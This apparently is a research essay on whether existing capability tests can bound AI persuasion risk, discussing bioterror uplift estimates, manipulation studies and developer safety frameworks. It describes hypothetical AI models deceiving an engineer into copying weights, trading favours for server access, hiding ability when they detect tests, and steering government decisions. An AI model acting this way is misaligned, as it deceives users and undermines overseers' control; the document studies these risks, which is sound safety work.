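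The argument that existing tests cover influence starts from the fact that a persuaded person must still be able to do the harm. Suppose a model convinces somebody to make a dangerous virus. If that person lacks the skill, the model has to supply it, and developers already test for this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. If the person has the skill, they could have made the virus without the model. That risk already exists, so on this argument the model adds nothing to it.

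*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes two uplift tests. In one, people with science degrees get three months in a laboratory to make a strain of influenza, and the model crosses the threshold if it raises their success rate by 10 percentage points. In the other, they spend two weeks planning an attack, and judges chosen by the US national security community score the plans. A model that did badly on both tests would be of little use to an unskilled recruit.

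Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment, and that about 20% of them, or 30,000 people, could make a known virus. Human persuaders have had plenty of time to recruit these people, yet there is no known case of anyone deliberately starting an epidemic. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay that predicts that AI will be able to take power through human proxies, reports a friend's objection that something like an efficient market for power already exists, in which people notice new forms of influence and push back. If the friend is right, someone would soon have used any easy way of turning experts into killers.

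### What the skilled person was missing

The same figures show what is wrong with the second half of the argument. Righetti estimates that only about 0.3 in a million of these biologists would try to make a virus for an attack in any given year. Among 30,000 people, that comes to

$$30{,}000 \times \frac{0.3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.009$$

attempts a year, or one every 110 years or so. If a model talked a single one of them into trying, it would add as many attempts as the whole group would otherwise make in a century. The world already bears the risk from skilled people who want to kill. It does not yet bear the risk from skilled people who would want to only after a model had worked on them.

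Righetti's full model multiplies the number of capable people by the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. If AI crossed the thresholds on both uplift tests, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Because the model multiplies these factors, making everyone seven times as likely to try would have the same effect without any technical help. Among the biologists, the share who would try would rise from 0.3 to 2.1 per million, or fewer than two extra people per million.

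These estimates are subjective, and the 90% range around the 1.05% estimate runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%. Righetti proposes no test of whether AI makes people more willing to attack, though the estimates for people without a biology doctorate assume their willingness doubles.

A defender of the reduction could reply that so few people try because the act is monstrous, and that talking someone into it would therefore be extremely hard. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how much influence a model can have over people, and an uplift test provides no evidence for it.

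Risk models for hacking already account for AI changing the number of attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contribute to the extra risk, and none dominates. The paper is about people who use AI as a tool, so the extra attackers presumably appear because AI makes attacks easier. An AI model that recruited people would also increase the number of attackers.

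The second half of the reduction also assumes that skilled people who do no harm have decided against it. The engineer in the backup example never made that decision. She could have copied the folder on any day of the past year but had no reason to until the model gave her a false one. An unwitting collaborator needs no bad intent, so the rarity of bad intent doesn't protect against this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions a July 2026 incident at Anthropic in which AI agents used social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving access or information.

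Sometimes people have the means and the wish to act but hold back because they doubt others will join them. One of Linch's examples of persuasion is making people believe that all the other generals support a coup. If each general believes this, all of them may come to support it, with troops they already had and without learning any new skill.

### Four links in a chain

For a model to cause harm through a person, four things have to happen:

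$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{persuade}) \times P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped})$$

An attempt succeeds only if the model reaches the person, the model persuades them to do the task, they are able to do it with the model's help, and nobody stops them. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table applies the formula to four kinds of collaborator. Its last two columns give the number of successes if the model tried a million such people or groups, with its technical help in the first of these columns and without it in the second.

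| Collaborator | Reach | Persuade | Able | Not stopped | Successes per million | Without technical help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and unplaced: a shop assistant, asked to make a virus | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Skilled: a biologist, asked to make a virus | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Well placed: an engineer, asked to "fix a backup" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 900 | 900 |
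| A group with mixed skills, asked to make a virus | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The abilities of the shop assistant and the biologist come from Righetti, who puts them at 0.1% and 20% without AI and 1% and 40% with a model that crosses both thresholds. All the other numbers are invented. The rows shouldn't be compared, since there are far more shop assistants than biologists, and a stolen model is a different harm from an epidemic. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, because the drop between them is the most reassurance a failed uplift test can give.

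The reduction works well for the shop assistant. Without technical help, the number of successes falls by nine tenths, leaving only the small chance that an untrained person succeeds alone. Tests of attack planning also help to bound the fourth factor, since a model that plans badly can't do much to keep its recruit from getting caught.

For the biologist, the number of successes only halves. The chance of persuading them now matters more, and if it were 0.01 instead of 0.001, there would be ten times as many successes with or without the AI model's help. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, gives a reason to take this case seriously. When an attack requires many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors become the more likely perpetrators. An AI model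 that is a poor laboratory coach doesn't remove any steps, so it would have to recruit skilled people, and the uplift test is least informative about them.

A skilled person working with a model may also be able to do things that neither could do alone. In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that closely integrated pairs of humans and AI systems will probably become dangerous before AI does on its own. They label the essay "paranoid speculation", but they sensibly point out that neither a trial with novices nor a test of the model alone measures what an expert could do with the model.

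The engineer needs almost no technical help, because she already knows how to copy a folder. Tests of the model's hacking ability bound the risk from a different route to the weights. In some cases the harm is itself a decision. Balesni and colleagues give the example of an AI system that convinces its developer's leadership to loosen safety testing. An executive can do this by approving a document, and a model that is bad at programming and virology is no less able to ask for that approval.

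Tests built around individuals can miss what a group can do by combining one member's laboratory skill with another's money and a third's building. In a passage quoted by *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biotechnology at a British think tank, complain that work on AI and biology concentrates on a lone attacker and neglects groups and states. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a likeable but not necessarily clever AI acting as go-between for five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trust one another through it. The AI would need little technical knowledge to introduce them and pass on messages.

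But recruiting a whole group of strangers to a murderous plan would be extraordinarily difficult. If each of five people had a 0.001 chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five agreed would be

$$0.001^5 = 10^{-15}$$

The 0.0001 in the table is reasonable only if the members persuade one another, or if one or two know the aim and the rest think they are running ordinary errands. A model with money could also pay people to run the errands. The same commenter has the impression that engineers and security experts, who would be the most useful members, are less likely than other people to become attached to an AI.

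### Persuading people with the truth

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that a model could persuade people without manipulating them. A test of manipulation, which all four examples might suggest is the missing test, could therefore miss some of a model's influence. According to the paper, the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest as well as yours and show them the evidence. A model that is good at finding such actions can be very persuasive without lying or playing on anyone's emotions. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since a model willing to deceive has more options.

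Any two people may have few such deals to make with each other, but a persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the benefit. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal power. Seniority had left many senators on committees they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, got senators better places, and built up favours he could call in later. Many senators made these deals even though they disliked and distrusted him.

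An AI system could do something similar on a small scale at work. Suppose an engineer wants to go home, and her assistant truthfully tells her that it could finish the job overnight if it had access to the live servers. She grants the access, and it finishes the job. A test that counts lies or manipulative techniques would not flag the conversation. If thousands of people make the same bargain, each benefits, and the model gains access to thousands of systems. Binder points out that each person who refused would lose the whole benefit but barely slow the model's gain in power.

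This partly avoids a well-known sceptical prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object that persuasion tests cost participants little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus given up to charity. The objection still applies to the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI beat professional canvassers but only £1 was at stake. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about self-interest, the engineer would still grant the access, because granting it suits her.

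Honest deals have limits too. Hardly any virologist would release a virus in exchange for a favour, so Binder's argument applies much better to a gradual build-up of access and influence than to deliberate killing. Competition between AI systems might also reduce what any one of them gains, though Binder worries that the best deal-maker could use its early gains to pull further ahead. Finding good deals for many people at once takes knowledge and planning, which a weak model may lack. Because this ability doesn't depend on skill at hacking or laboratory work, a developer would have to test for it separately.

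*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* raises a similar question about trust. Its main example is a politician whose AI assistant falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The assistant has been right about surprising things before, and it summarises most of what the politician reads. A sceptic in the comments asks what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that ordinary human advisers couldn't. The author replies that much of the influence would come from being useful and controlling information, and that the AI may not need to be especially good at persuasion. The sceptic then suggests calling the problem deference to a competent AI.

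The reduction is somewhat persuasive here. The essay is about AI systems that outperform people at every remote job, and no developer could make an inability argument for such a system. Nobody would defer on government strategy to a model that was bad at strategy. But people trust a model on particular tasks, and earning that trust can require far less ability. An engineer may believe an assistant about backups because it has been right about backups.

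### Persuasion and takeover

Barnes's 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, left open whether persuasion is a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of aligning AI, or just one of the ways the world might change. Linch takes the firmer view that AI would need superhuman persuasion for many of the takeover routes that are most likely and could come soonest. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes crude threats and simply paying people. Many people in AI safety treat persuasion as one risk among many to track, but Linch thinks it is among the most important.

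After new evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive, or be in wide use, before AI research is fully automated. If automation comes first, tests of AI research skill would rule out a developer's inability argument before superhuman persuasion became an issue. That makes the gap less important for the most capable models, but it makes little difference to the backup example, where the model only needs to be as persuasive as a believable colleague.

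A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that a persuasive AI that gained power but couldn't run civilisation without humans would be in much the same position as a chief executive who imposes a set of values on people. Another commenter replies that the AI would convince everyone that AI alignment is solved, speed up the development of robots that could replace people, and then take over. That plan requires working robots, so a permanent takeover still depends on technical progress. But causing a catastrophe on the scale that safety cases consider, such as 1,000 deaths, doesn't require the ability to run civilisation afterwards.

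### Could anyone do it today?

To check whether tests of other capabilities already cover persuasion for a particular harm, a developer can ask whether any person or group could cause that harm today if they wanted to or were deceived into it. If nobody could, persuasion alone won't make it possible, and tests of the model's own knowledge and skill put an upper limit on the risk. For example, Righetti treats discovering a virus worse than any that scientists know how to make as a separate barrier. A model that can't help with that discovery couldn't get the virus made even by persuading every virologist, because none of them know how to make it.

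The reduction also holds where a model has no way to influence anyone. Balesni and colleagues observe that even a superhumanly persuasive model couldn't use that ability if it could only sort inputs into categories and write nothing else.

Tests of other capabilities don't cover influence over people who already have the means to cause harm. These people might act only once they have a motive, a false belief or a few allies, and a model can supply any of these without passing a technical test. Examples include stealing a model's weights, loosening safety rules and releasing a virus that thousands of biologists could already make.

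The developer could still argue that technically weak models are also weak persuaders. Balesni and colleagues would accept a gap in the tests if failure on the existing tests strongly predicted failure on the missing ones. The known correlations between persuasion and general capability are too weak to support that prediction.

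## Why is it hard to set an upper limit on persuasive ability?

A developer who can't infer a model's persuasive ability from other test scores has to measure it directly. If the model gets a volunteer to sign a petition, it can do at least that much. But an inability argument depends on the most the model could get anyone to do, and experiments with people are poor at showing that.

Hacking tests come closer to setting an upper limit, because testers can build a copy of the target and let the model carry out the whole attack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6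 Astra* used current off-the-shelf software and hardware as targets. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest group, which is evidence of where its ability stopped.

The copies aren't always perfect. For one attack, Irregular had switched off a browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains intruders. But the testers knew exactly what they had changed, so they could name the extra step a real attacker would need. They could also wipe the machine and start again. Testers can't copy an engineer, and if a model tricks her once, she will remember it the next time.

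### Small stakes

The full test would also be unethical to run. A researcher can't have a model try to persuade volunteers to poison a reservoir, because the model might succeed. Researchers could stage the harm, as Milgram did, but participants would still have to live with what they agreed to do, and they might realize the harm is fake.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) shows what an ethics board will allow. The researchers gave an AI agent an incentive and hid it from participants during the conversation. Participants had consented to the procedures, the scenarios were deliberately limited, and the researchers revealed the incentive at the end.

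*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using simulated listeners and measuring only whether a model tried to persuade them. The study covered 600 topics and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was willing to argue for joining the terrorist group ISIS. This is useful evidence about what models are willing to attempt, but it doesn't show whether they would have persuaded a real person.

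So researchers measure what a model can do when little is at stake, and anyone judging the risk of catastrophe has to extrapolate from that. Nobody knows how steeply a model's success falls as its requests become more serious. Researchers could have the model ask people for £1, then £10, then £100, and draw a curve through the results, but all of these requests would be far less serious than a catastrophic one. The curve also wouldn't cover the engineer in the backup example, who thinks that what she is being asked to do is harmless.

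### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The Google DeepMind experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are probably the most thorough attempt to measure manipulation within these limits. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky, or chose between two fictional dietary supplements.

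Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, while it secretly argued for one side. The rest turned over cards that also favoured one side, so comparing the two groups shows what the model added beyond one-sided reading. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was to sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and the other was to give up or risk a bonus of a few dollars or less.

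The researchers reported odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched to the fund that the model promoted and 175 did not, when the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.4$$

and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the model with instructions to manipulate, and the second is for the model with only a goal.

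| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched to the promoted side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

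The most important result for an inability argument is that success in one domain did not predict success in another, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work. A tester who had tested persuasion only on supplements would have found almost no effect, because just one of the eight health ratios was clearly above 1 and one was clearly below it. Yet the same model had very large effects on people's investment choices. Even within finance, it changed people's beliefs far more than it changed whether they asked for an adviser.

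An upper limit has to cover requests that nobody has tested, including requests to copy files or skip a safety check. These results give no reason to think that a weak result on supplements would carry over to those requests, although a test of three domains and one model can't show that domains never predict one another.

The model's poor result on health may reflect unusually persuasive cards rather than weakness at discussing health. The health cards, which imitated customer reviews, strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who were neutral or already leaned toward the cards' position, compared with 17% for the finance cards. With manipulative instructions, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59% in health and 49% in finance, so by that measure it did slightly better in health. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that safety training made the model more cautious and repetitive on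 health topics. A developer who reported only the odds ratio could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability to persuade, when the result was due to good cards or a safeguard.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to act or commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less. Results from British volunteers therefore don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive the model could be to all its users.

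### Trying and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy, meaning whether people changed their minds or acted, separately from propensity. To measure propensity, they had an automated judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

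More than tripling the amount of manipulation made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. The judge was also unreliable in borderline cases, agreeing with human raters only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set. Still, a developer can't treat a low count of manipulative tactics as evidence of low persuasive ability.

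Google DeepMind had already tested persuasion and deception in 2024, with tasks such as building rapport and defending a falsehood. Dassanayake and colleagues note that these were the most advanced of the dangerous capabilities the company tested that year. The newer studies, which inform the company's capability threshold for harmful manipulation, are much larger but still cover only text conversations between one model and one person. King says the company is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

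### Getting the model's best effort

A low score might also mean that the testers got less out of the model than somebody else could. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how such losses build up. Suppose a test depends on nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning, and each choice preserves 90% of what the model can do. If the losses are independent, the test shows

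$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

or 39% of the model's ability. In reality the choices interact, so this is only a rough guide.

A model's persuasive ability is especially hard to elicit because practice requires people. A model can attack a machine repeatedly and find out each time whether the attack worked, but the reward model that made a small Llama more persuasive needed tens of thousands of conversations with people. Testers can't rely on a standard prompt either, since Chen and colleagues found that the same instructions can make one model more persuasive and another less. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics, partly for reasons like these.

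Ethical constraints also limit elicitation. Akbulut and colleagues could prompt the model more aggressively with simulated participants than with real ones. Developers may therefore never test the most manipulative version of a model on real people before release, even though that is the version an inability argument most needs to cover.

### Simulated people

Simulated listeners are cheap and testing on them harms nobody, so they would work well if they reacted as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 391 people in the UK in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Each participant gave an opinion on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments about them. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion.

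Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in the average result. But most of the models understated how many people held extreme views, and the simulated people changed their minds more often than real people and by smaller amounts. Real people tended either to keep their views or to change them a lot. This kind of error is bad for setting an upper limit, because a simulation can get the average right while missing the few people who change dramatically.

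Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, saw a similar split in conversations with GPT-5. About half of the participants barely changed their beliefs, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. An ordinary language model playing the listener didn't reproduce these human patterns well. A version that tracked its beliefs with explicit probabilities seemed much more human, though another language model made that judgment. Changing the simulated listener also changed which AI persuader performed best, so a developer could make a model look weaker by choosing a different listener.

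The persuader may also behave differently with simulated participants. When Gemini 3 Pro talked to them, 64.5% of its replies contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it was given only a goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could argue badly on purpose to hide its ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The answers were scored by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

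These were ordinary chats and coding sessions, and recognising a test is different from underperforming in it. But recognition can affect results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. That experiment concerned propensity and doesn't show that any model has deliberately done badly at persuasion, but it does mean that a developer needs some reason to believe a failure is genuine. A model may also recognise a persuasion test because a participant who wants to discuss basic income for exactly ten minutes doesn't seem much like an ordinary user.

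### People and models both change

People's resistance to AI persuasion can change without anyone tracking it, whereas software on a test machine stays the same until someone updates it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants did a role-playing exercise that taught them how language models learn. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the control group's. If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. An upper limit measured today might become too high as the public learns more about AI, or too low if people get used to following an assistant that is usually right.

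Published results also lag behind the models. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the typical paper used models much less capable than the best available at the time of testing. The gap was about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. The gap was much smaller in the few papers that gave a testing date, so missing dates may inflate the overall estimate.

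*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, found that the newest model in a study was typically about nine months old when the study appeared. Randomised trials, which include most persuasion experiments, seem to be slower. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials used models about 14 months older than those in the type of study they were compared with.

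A developer can avoid much of this delay by testing its own model before release, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro, rather than citing published experiments on another developer's older model.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer overcame all of these problems by finding an ethical test that closely resembled a dangerous request, eliciting the model's full ability, and running 10,000 independent trials on people typical of its users. Even if none of them complied, the result would not rule out a lot of harm.

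If the true chance of success in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3.0$$

When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

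Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 trials, roughly the total number of participants in the nine Google DeepMind studies, the upper bound is 0.03%. That percentage of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 360,000 people.

The true number could be zero, and most of those 360,000 people would have no means of causing a catastrophe. But if 12,000 users are well placed, as in the earlier example, and as easy to persuade as everyone else, a rate of 0.03% would mean the model could persuade three or four of them. To lower the bound to one person among all the users, the developer would need 3.6 billion clean trials, which is three times the number of users.

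The same arithmetic applies to hacking. A model that fails to break into a network 12 times might still have a success rate of up to 22%. But testers can repeat a hacking attempt far more easily, and they can add easier versions of the task to create the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend. The difficulty ratings aren't always right, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones. For persuasion, nobody has shown which harmless requests count as easier versions of a catastrophic one.

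A developer could reply that no safety test is exhaustive. A drug trial with 10,000 patients can miss a side effect that harms one person in 5,000, and regulators approve drugs anyway. Experiments can also rule out large average effects. If 5,000 people talked to a model, 5,000 did not, and the two groups' average opinions ended up the same, the average effect would almost certainly be smaller than about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale (assuming a standard deviation of 30 points). That would be good evidence that the model could not swing public opinion with one conversation per person.

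This reply is reasonable for harms that require many people to change a little, but much weaker when one person is enough. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a model can learn to target the people most vulnerable to it, as the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did, and a side effect can't. And current models haven't produced the reassuring averages that the reply requires. In Google DeepMind's finance test, 65% of people switched to the fund promoted by a model instructed to manipulate them, compared with 35% of those who read the cards.

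## How do developers and regulators treat the risk today?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a main safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Of the three, only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for manipulation, and it concerns people misusing a model. The risk of a model influencing people for its own ends comes up mainly in Anthropic's risk reports, where Anthropic mostly argues that its models are unlikely to try this, rather than that they would be bad at it.

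### A threshold for misuse

Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September 2025 with the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new tests of manipulation that included human participants.

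Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still includes the manipulation threshold. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a lot.

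The company recommends the same level of security for a model that reaches this threshold as for one that reaches its weapons or hacking thresholds. It gives two reasons for not going higher: harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly, and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons make sense for propaganda, but less sense for the engineer in the backup example, who could copy the folder in a minute. The word "systematically" also seems to exclude a model that persuades one person once, even if that person works at a power grid.

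This matters because the framework contains an explicit inability argument. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its thresholds, on the grounds that "it should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. It chose the thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities each route needs. This method is much like the capability graph that Balesni and colleagues describe, and it has the same weakness if it misses a route.

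The misalignment thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework cover AI research, and stealth combined with the model's awareness of its own situation, but not influence over people. The company defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. That might include persuading an overseer, though the company doesn't mention it. Its manipulation tests would still be relevant to a misaligned model.

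Harmful manipulation is one of the four risk areas in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) bases its tests on its nine studies with human participants. The results are hard to compare with the threshold because the framework gives no figure for a "substantial" change and doesn't name the high-stakes contexts.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

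OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, so persuasive ability no longer triggers that requirement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It does not state which of these persuasion fails. The most likely reasons are that persuasion is hard to measure and that changes in public opinion are slow and reversible. But persuading an engineer to copy a model's weights to somebody else's server would easily meet the last criterion, because nobody could recall the weights afterward.

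OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways. It would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continue to investigate misuse such as influence operations. These measures address what people do with the models. OpenAI would also rely on its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec covers what a model does on its own initiative, but it addresses only the model's propensity to manipulate people, not its ability to do so.

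OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have restored persuasion to the framework's tracked categories, but it does include persuasion in a second document, which it wrote to satisfy regulators.

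### What the law brought back

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Companies can sign the code as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must follow a structured process to identify their models' systemic risks, which includes examining each risk's sources and the model's capabilities. The pressure is uneven for now because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

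OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the EU code, and it also serves as the safety framework that California law requires. It covers four systemic risks:

- hacking;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of these risks except harmful manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as early and exploratory, and thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

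OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so the engineer's case doesn't fit there very well. Her case fits better under loss of control, which includes a model that evades its developer's controls or does something that would be extortion or theft if a human did it, so a model that blackmailed her would count. But the abilities that OpenAI lists in its tiers for loss of control are things like completing software projects, avoiding detection and acquiring resources, and getting a person to do something isn't among them.

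The thresholds in Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, don't cover harmful manipulation, but the company assesses that risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for California's law. Its tests for manipulation include a simulated influence campaign, whose results it judged inconclusive.

Two of the three companies address manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their main frameworks, so regulation has probably had more effect here than criticism. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific review and sets no requirements.

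### When the model is the one with the goal

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to assessing what a misaligned model could do through people. Anthropic (2025) finalised the first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. It covered harm caused largely by the model's own actions and set aside threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans" play a central role. Anthropic presumably wanted to exclude terrorists and other people who misuse a model, but the wording also excludes cases where a model persuades someone to knowingly help it cause harm. The engineer's case would still be in scope, since she doesn't intend any harm.

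Anthropic argued in the pilot that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and bad at hiding what it was doing. It found this strongly reassuring about plans that need sustained, careful work, but less reassuring about harm from a single action. A message about a failed backup falls into the second category, because sending it takes only one action.

The last route to catastrophe on the pilot's list was "decision sabotage" in major governments, and it appears again in the February 2026 report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. In this scenario, a model helps to determine which information and ideas reach important officials, and uses this to steer the government towards its own interests. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the remaining risk once the risk inside AI companies is set aside. It gives three reasons for thinking that the danger is low:

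| Reason | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| The model has no consistent tendency to do this | Strong |
| Governments use models in limited ways | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Weak |

Anthropic's argument depends on how the model behaves and how governments use it, not on the model being unable to persuade people. This seems sensible, because a model that summarises what a minister reads could have a lot of influence just through what it leaves out. It also means that evidence of a model's persuasiveness doesn't refute the argument.

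The evidence on both points is fairly limited. Anthropic thinks Claude would behave the same way in government, but bases this on "a few very lightweight assessments". It expects governments to give models limited roles because they are cautious about new technology, and accepts that its argument would be in doubt if a major government that uses Claude came to rely heavily on any language model for high-stakes decisions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) also reports that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in some tests. The testers had told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, so this doesn't show that it has goals of its own. But people often give AI agents narrow objectives, and an official might well do so.

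### A request that is rare and simple

For each of the eight routes in the February report, Anthropic rates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complicated its actions would be. If a plan needs frequent misbehaviour, Anthropic would expect to have seen signs of the goal behind it. If it needs complicated actions, the model's limited reliability makes failure more likely. Anthropic's general evidence is therefore most reassuring about harm that requires frequent misbehaviour, complicated actions or both.

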